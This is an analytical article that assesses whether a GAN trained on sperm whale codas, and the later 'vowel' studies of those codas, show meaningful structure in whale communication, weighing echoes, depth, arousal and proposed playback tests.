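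Retraining the generator from different random starts tests whether effects outside the training range are accidents of the starting weights. Slopes that training never adjusted should vary between runs, like the weight in f(t) that could just as well have been −2, 0 or 2. If the effects above 1 were as consistent across ten whale networks as the effects between 0 and 1, the effects above 1 would probably not be accidents. They could still come from something that all networks of this design do at high values, such as turning stray peaks into clicks.

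Researchers could test whether the extreme values alone produce this result by training the same design only on codas with five clicks. They would only need to leave out 4R2, the one coda type of the five in the training data that has four clicks. The network would then have no differences in the number of clicks to learn. If one of its bits still stood out by adding clicks as its value was raised to 12.5, the extreme values alone could explain the original result. If none did, the case that bit 1 reflects something the network learned from the whales' codas would be much stronger.

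## From what the model encodes to what the whales do

Even if the whale network's bits reflect something it learned in training, it learned only from recordings. Beguš and colleagues reason that if sperm whales put information into their codas, and a network learns to imitate the codas well, what the network encodes probably indicates what might be meaningful to the whales. This argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

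| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network encodes a property | Effects at ordinary code values, in several retrained networks |
| The recordings contain that structure | Measurements of real codas, preferably ones outside the training data |
| The whales produce it | Recordings that rule out echoes and effects of the equipment |
| The whales use it | Different responses from other whales when only that property changes |

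Whales could produce a difference without using it to communicate. A cold changes a person's voice, and listeners may notice, but the change isn't part of the language.

### What else is in a recording

The discriminator compares generated sounds with recordings, so the generator has to imitate everything in them. If an underwater microphone weakens certain frequencies, or clicks come back as echoes, convincing imitations will have the same flaws. They may also include traces of a second whale, since Beguš and colleagues discarded many recordings with too much overlap between whales but could not remove all of it. An excited whale might also tense its muscles and change the sound of its clicks without signalling anything.

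The network Q doesn't filter out such differences. If a share p of codas has some property, the most information that the property can carry about the code is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose half the recordings come from a muffled microphone, and whales use a special click in one coda out of ten. The muffling can carry 1 bit and the special click only 0.47 bits. If Q detects both equally well, training favours the muffling.

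### Three reasons to trust the network

Beguš and colleagues argue that a code of only five bits forces the network to prioritize important properties. But five coda types can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Training pushes the generator to make all five bits recoverable, and if it succeeds, at least 2.7 bits must come from differences within the types. Those differences could matter to whales or could come from depth or equipment. A property essential to a realistic coda can also depend on the 95 noise latents and never appear in the code.

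They also point out that the same kind of network finds words and rules in human speech, where researchers can check the results. This is good evidence that it can find linguistic structure without labels. However, the recordings of repeated syllables all came from one speaker, which left few other differences for the code to pick up. Researchers could train the network on words recorded with two different microphones and see whether a bit encodes the microphone.

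They would then know how often the method is wrong as well as right. Suppose it picks out 90% of the linguistic properties in speech but also 50% of the accidental ones. If half of the candidate properties in whale codas are meaningful, only about 64% of those it picks out will be meaningful.

Their third reason is that one bit appears to encode the number of clicks, which biologists already used to classify codas. Different clans use different coda types, which is separate evidence that the types matter socially. But the number of clicks is also one of the most conspicuous features of a recording, so a method that picked out conspicuous features would find it whether or not it meant anything to whales.

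The method can find only properties that researchers choose to measure, as Beguš and colleagues acknowledge. Bits 2 and 4 matched none of the properties they tested, so those bits may encode something that nobody measured.

### Two kinds of coda

Because some bits seemed to control frequency, the researchers went back to real codas. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, published in *Open Mind* in November 2025, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues analysed 1,375 codas recorded by tags attached to the whales that produced them. The codas came from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project, which also supplied the network's training data. The researchers removed the silences between clicks so that each coda became a continuous sound, then looked for peaks in its frequency spectrum.

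The researchers found two kinds of coda. One has a single peak below 10 kHz, at 5,780 Hz on average, and the other has two, at 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. Such peaks, called formants, distinguish human vowels. The researchers named the first kind "a-coda vowels" and the second "i-coda vowels" because the formants of a human "i" are further apart than those of an "a". They counted 724 a-codas and 397 i-codas from ten whales. In some codas the peaks also rose or fell from click to click, and the researchers call these diphthongs, after vowels that glide, such as the one in "boy".

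One of the researchers labelled the codas by eye, and software agreed with 80 to 100% of the labels, depending on the whale. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers chose the software settings that best matched the labels for each whale.

A separate analysis classified each click by itself. In 78% of codas, all the clicks were of the same kind. If each click independently had a 35% chance of being the i kind, only about 12% of five-click codas would be uniform. The kind of click therefore varies mostly from coda to coda. But a whale's depth and the position of its tag hardly change during a coda, so they could also make the clicks within a coda alike.

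Changes between neighbouring codas are better evidence that whales control the difference. In one sequence, a whale named Pinchy produced two a-codas, then five i-codas, then another a-coda, all with the 1+1+3 rhythm. Any explanation based on depth, equipment or excitement has to account for such quick changes.

### Depth and movement

The tags also recorded how each whale moved. The frequency of the peak had almost no correlation with the whale's heading (0.002) or roll (0.01), and a weak one with its pitch, the angle of its body up or down (−0.26). The correlation with depth was 0.59, so depth can account for about 35% (0.59²) of the variation in frequency.

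Beguš and colleagues expected depth to have an effect, because water pressure compresses the air sac that they think shapes the sound. But they point out that both kinds of coda occur at various depths, and that one whale produced a falling pattern and then a rising one during the same moderate dive. These examples show that depth doesn't fully determine the pattern, but not how much it changes the odds of an i-coda. The researchers could estimate that by comparing codas of the same type from the same whale at the same depth.

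Depth also matters for interpreting the network. A generator that had learned only that some clicks come from deeper whales would still vary the frequency of the clicks, and a researcher who measured the output would report that a bit encodes mean frequency.

It is uncertain whether the air sac can produce both kinds of coda. The researchers model it as a tube closed at both ends, with resonances at

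fₙ = nc / 2L

where c is the speed of sound in air, 343 metres per second, and L is the tube's length. A glide from 7,827 to 6,397 Hz would require the tube to lengthen from about 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres, which seems a feasible movement. But the same formula gives 3.0 centimetres for the peak of an average a-coda and 4.6 for the lower peak of an average i-coda. The second resonance of the longer tube would be at 7,514 Hz, while the observed peak is at 6,579. A more complicated shape might fit, but exact measurements of the sac are lacking.

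### Could the peaks be echoes?

Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports criticism from several marine biologists. Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, calls the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". Each sperm whale click is a series of pulses, and he says this can create ripples in a recording that look like the reported pattern. He thinks the researchers did too little to rule out such artefacts.

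When a sound overlaps with a copy of itself delayed by τ seconds, some frequencies grow stronger and others cancel, which leaves peaks 1/τ Hz apart. In these recordings, the second pulse came 3.1 milliseconds after the first on average, so it would produce peaks about 320 Hz apart. The two peaks of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart. The click-by-click analysis also stopped 1.5 milliseconds after the highest point of the click, before the second pulse usually arrives. The second pulse is therefore unlikely to explain the results of that analysis, although the labelling by eye used 15-millisecond segments that include later pulses.

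An echo with a shorter delay could still be responsible. Peaks 2,800 Hz apart require a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds, which fits within the shorter segment. Sound travels about 1,500 metres per second in water, so the echo's path would need to be about half a metre longer than the direct one. A reflection within or near the whale's head might provide this.

The researchers' one direct check comes from two whales, Sally and TBB, that once wore tags at the same time. Their tags recorded 17 codas in common, and the recordings matched almost completely, which is evidence against the pattern being an echo near one of the tags. But a reflection inside the head of the whale that made the coda would reach both tags. In that case the whale would produce the pattern, perhaps without controlling it.

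Beguš told Science News that he had always worried about artefacts but that the team had been very careful. He said the same pattern appears in codas that other laboratories recorded with different equipment, although this work was unpublished at the time. Such recordings would be strong evidence against a fault in the tags but weaker evidence against an echo inside the head, which would be present whatever equipment was used.

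### Patterns in how whales use the two kinds

Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, looked for patterns in the use of a-codas and i-codas. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in April 2026. According to Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, it covers more than 1,100 codas, and part of the analysis concentrates on four whales. The paper has five main findings:

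- The share of i-codas depends on the coda type.
- The a-codas are generally longer than the i-codas.
- The i-codas come in a short and a long form.
- Individual whales differ in the usual length of their codas.
- When a click at the edge of a coda doesn't match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda.

An earlier poster from the same group, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, gives figures that may differ from the published ones. About half of the 1+1+3 codas were i-codas, a larger share than in several other types. The short and long forms were clear in at least three of the four whales. The odds of a mismatched first click were about 3.7 times as high when a whale switched between the two kinds as when it did not.

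According to Kemeny, the researchers argue that these patterns would not appear if the vowels were just random by-products of click production. This argument rules out random by-products but not systematic ones. Suppose that whales make 1+1+3 codas at every depth and another type mainly in deep water, and that depth suppresses one of the two peaks. The share of i-codas would then differ between the types even if no whale controlled the peaks. The evidence from mismatched clicks has a similar weakness, because anything that changed gradually between codas could leave the first click resembling the previous coda.

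The difference in length is stronger evidence against a recording artefact, because an echo does not change the time between clicks. Something about the whale or its situation must affect both the frequencies and the timing. Excitement could affect both, so it is the more serious alternative.

### Alertness and emotion

Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, told Science News that the pattern may be related to arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the animal is. Similar patterns are common across the animal kingdom. Shane Gero, the biologist on the whale studies, agrees that the codas might encode an emotional state but wants to explore other possibilities. His team is collecting data on where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda.

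Pinchy's quick changes make a slow shift in mood a less likely explanation, but they could still be brief reactions to other whales. Even if arousal causes the pattern, listeners could still benefit from it, for example by learning that another whale is alarmed.

Ship noise offers a partial test. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sperm whales seem to change their calls when ships are near* describes a 2026 study in which the structure and timing of the vowel-like patterns changed when ships were nearby. The whales may have adjusted their codas to be heard, or the ships may have disturbed them, so the result fits both deliberate control and arousal. The study is also not an independent replication because, as Kemeny reports in *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026), it comes from Project CETI, the non-profit organisation behind the network and vowel studies.

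Rendell also objects that there is no evidence of whales responding to the pattern. Beguš and colleagues concede much of this in the vowel paper, where they write that the pattern has no established function and may be a consequence of some unknown mechanism. In Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Beguš says that the team does not know for certain whether the vowels carry meaning. Mason Youngblood, an outside researcher, says in the same article that the sounds can undeniably convey more information than people had thought. With 35% i-codas, the distinction could add at most 0.94 bits per coda, but this figure does not measure how much information whales actually convey.

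The dispute is partly about the word "vowel". Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, told Science News that readers may take the term to mean something like human language, though she thinks the pattern is well worth exploring. The researchers say they use it only as an analogy.

A transcript in the vowel paper allows a small test of whether whales respond to each other's vowels. It lists 17 pairs of clearly labelled codas that Pinchy and another whale made within a second of each other. The vowels match in 10 pairs. Given how often each whale used each vowel, chance alone would produce about 8 matches on average, and 10 or more about 28% of the time. The transcript therefore gives no good evidence of matching, though it is too short to rule it out.

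### How far the prediction came true

Beguš and colleagues describe the vowel paper as a case where a method for interpreting AI predicted an unknown fact that acoustic analysis later confirmed. The dates support this, since the preprint on the network appeared in 2023 and the vowel paper in 2025. The network's results gave the researchers reason to examine frequency, and they found structure there that biologists had not described at the level of whole codas.

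The prediction was much less specific than the finding, however. The network's bits matched mean frequency and its variation within a coda, and neither is the same as the number of peaks. If 72% of an i-coda's energy were in its upper peak, its mean frequency would be

0.28 × 3,757 + 0.72 × 6,579 ≈ 5,790 Hz

which is almost the same as that of an average a-coda. Beguš and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the patterns in real codas correspond "one-to-one" to the acoustic properties the network encoded. They also treat the independence of vowels and coda types as support for their separation of the bits, but the 2026 phonology paper found that the two are related.

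A researcher who had studied frequency without a network might well have found the same two kinds, since biologists had already reported multiple peaks in the clicks that sperm whales use for echolocation. The follow-up shows that the network gave a useful lead, but one success cannot show how reliable such leads are. To measure that, researchers would need to list in advance which properties the network does and does not encode, then have people who haven't seen the list look for structure in new recordings.

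Running Q on real codas would help here too. If bit 0 encodes the vowel difference, Q's estimate of bit 0 should differ between a-codas and i-codas with the same rhythm and from the same depth.

### Recordings and playback

To test for echoes, researchers could record the same coda with several microphones at different distances and angles. If the two peaks come from an echo outside the whale, their spacing should change with the microphone's position. For example, an echo that travels 30 centimetres farther than the direct sound would put the peaks 5,000 Hz apart instead of 2,800. If the spacing is the same at every microphone, the pattern forms inside the whale's head.

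Researchers could test for arousal by comparing a-codas and i-codas that one whale makes within a few minutes, at the same depth and during the same activity. The behaviour of neighbouring whales also matters. In Bromley's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'* (2025), Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with a talking parrot, says the next thing to study is what an animal is doing in the context of the others.

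Only an experiment on listeners can isolate the effect of the vowel. Researchers could take a recorded a-coda and add a second peak without changing the loudness or timing of the clicks. They would play one version repeatedly until the whales stopped reacting, then play either the other version or a new recording of the same vowel. A stronger reaction to the changed vowel would show that whales notice the difference. To check that the whales aren't reacting to the editing, the researchers should also turn i-codas into a-codas and include edited sounds that keep their original vowel.

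Whales might notice the difference between the two versions without using it to communicate. Researchers would have stronger evidence of use if whales consistently answered the two versions with different codas or different behaviour, and if the same vowel preceded the same behaviour in natural exchanges. They would also need to keep recording for some time after each playback, because a whale might still respond after a few seconds of silence. Elephants sometimes take several minutes to respond to their names, according to a researcher whose talk Bromley describes.
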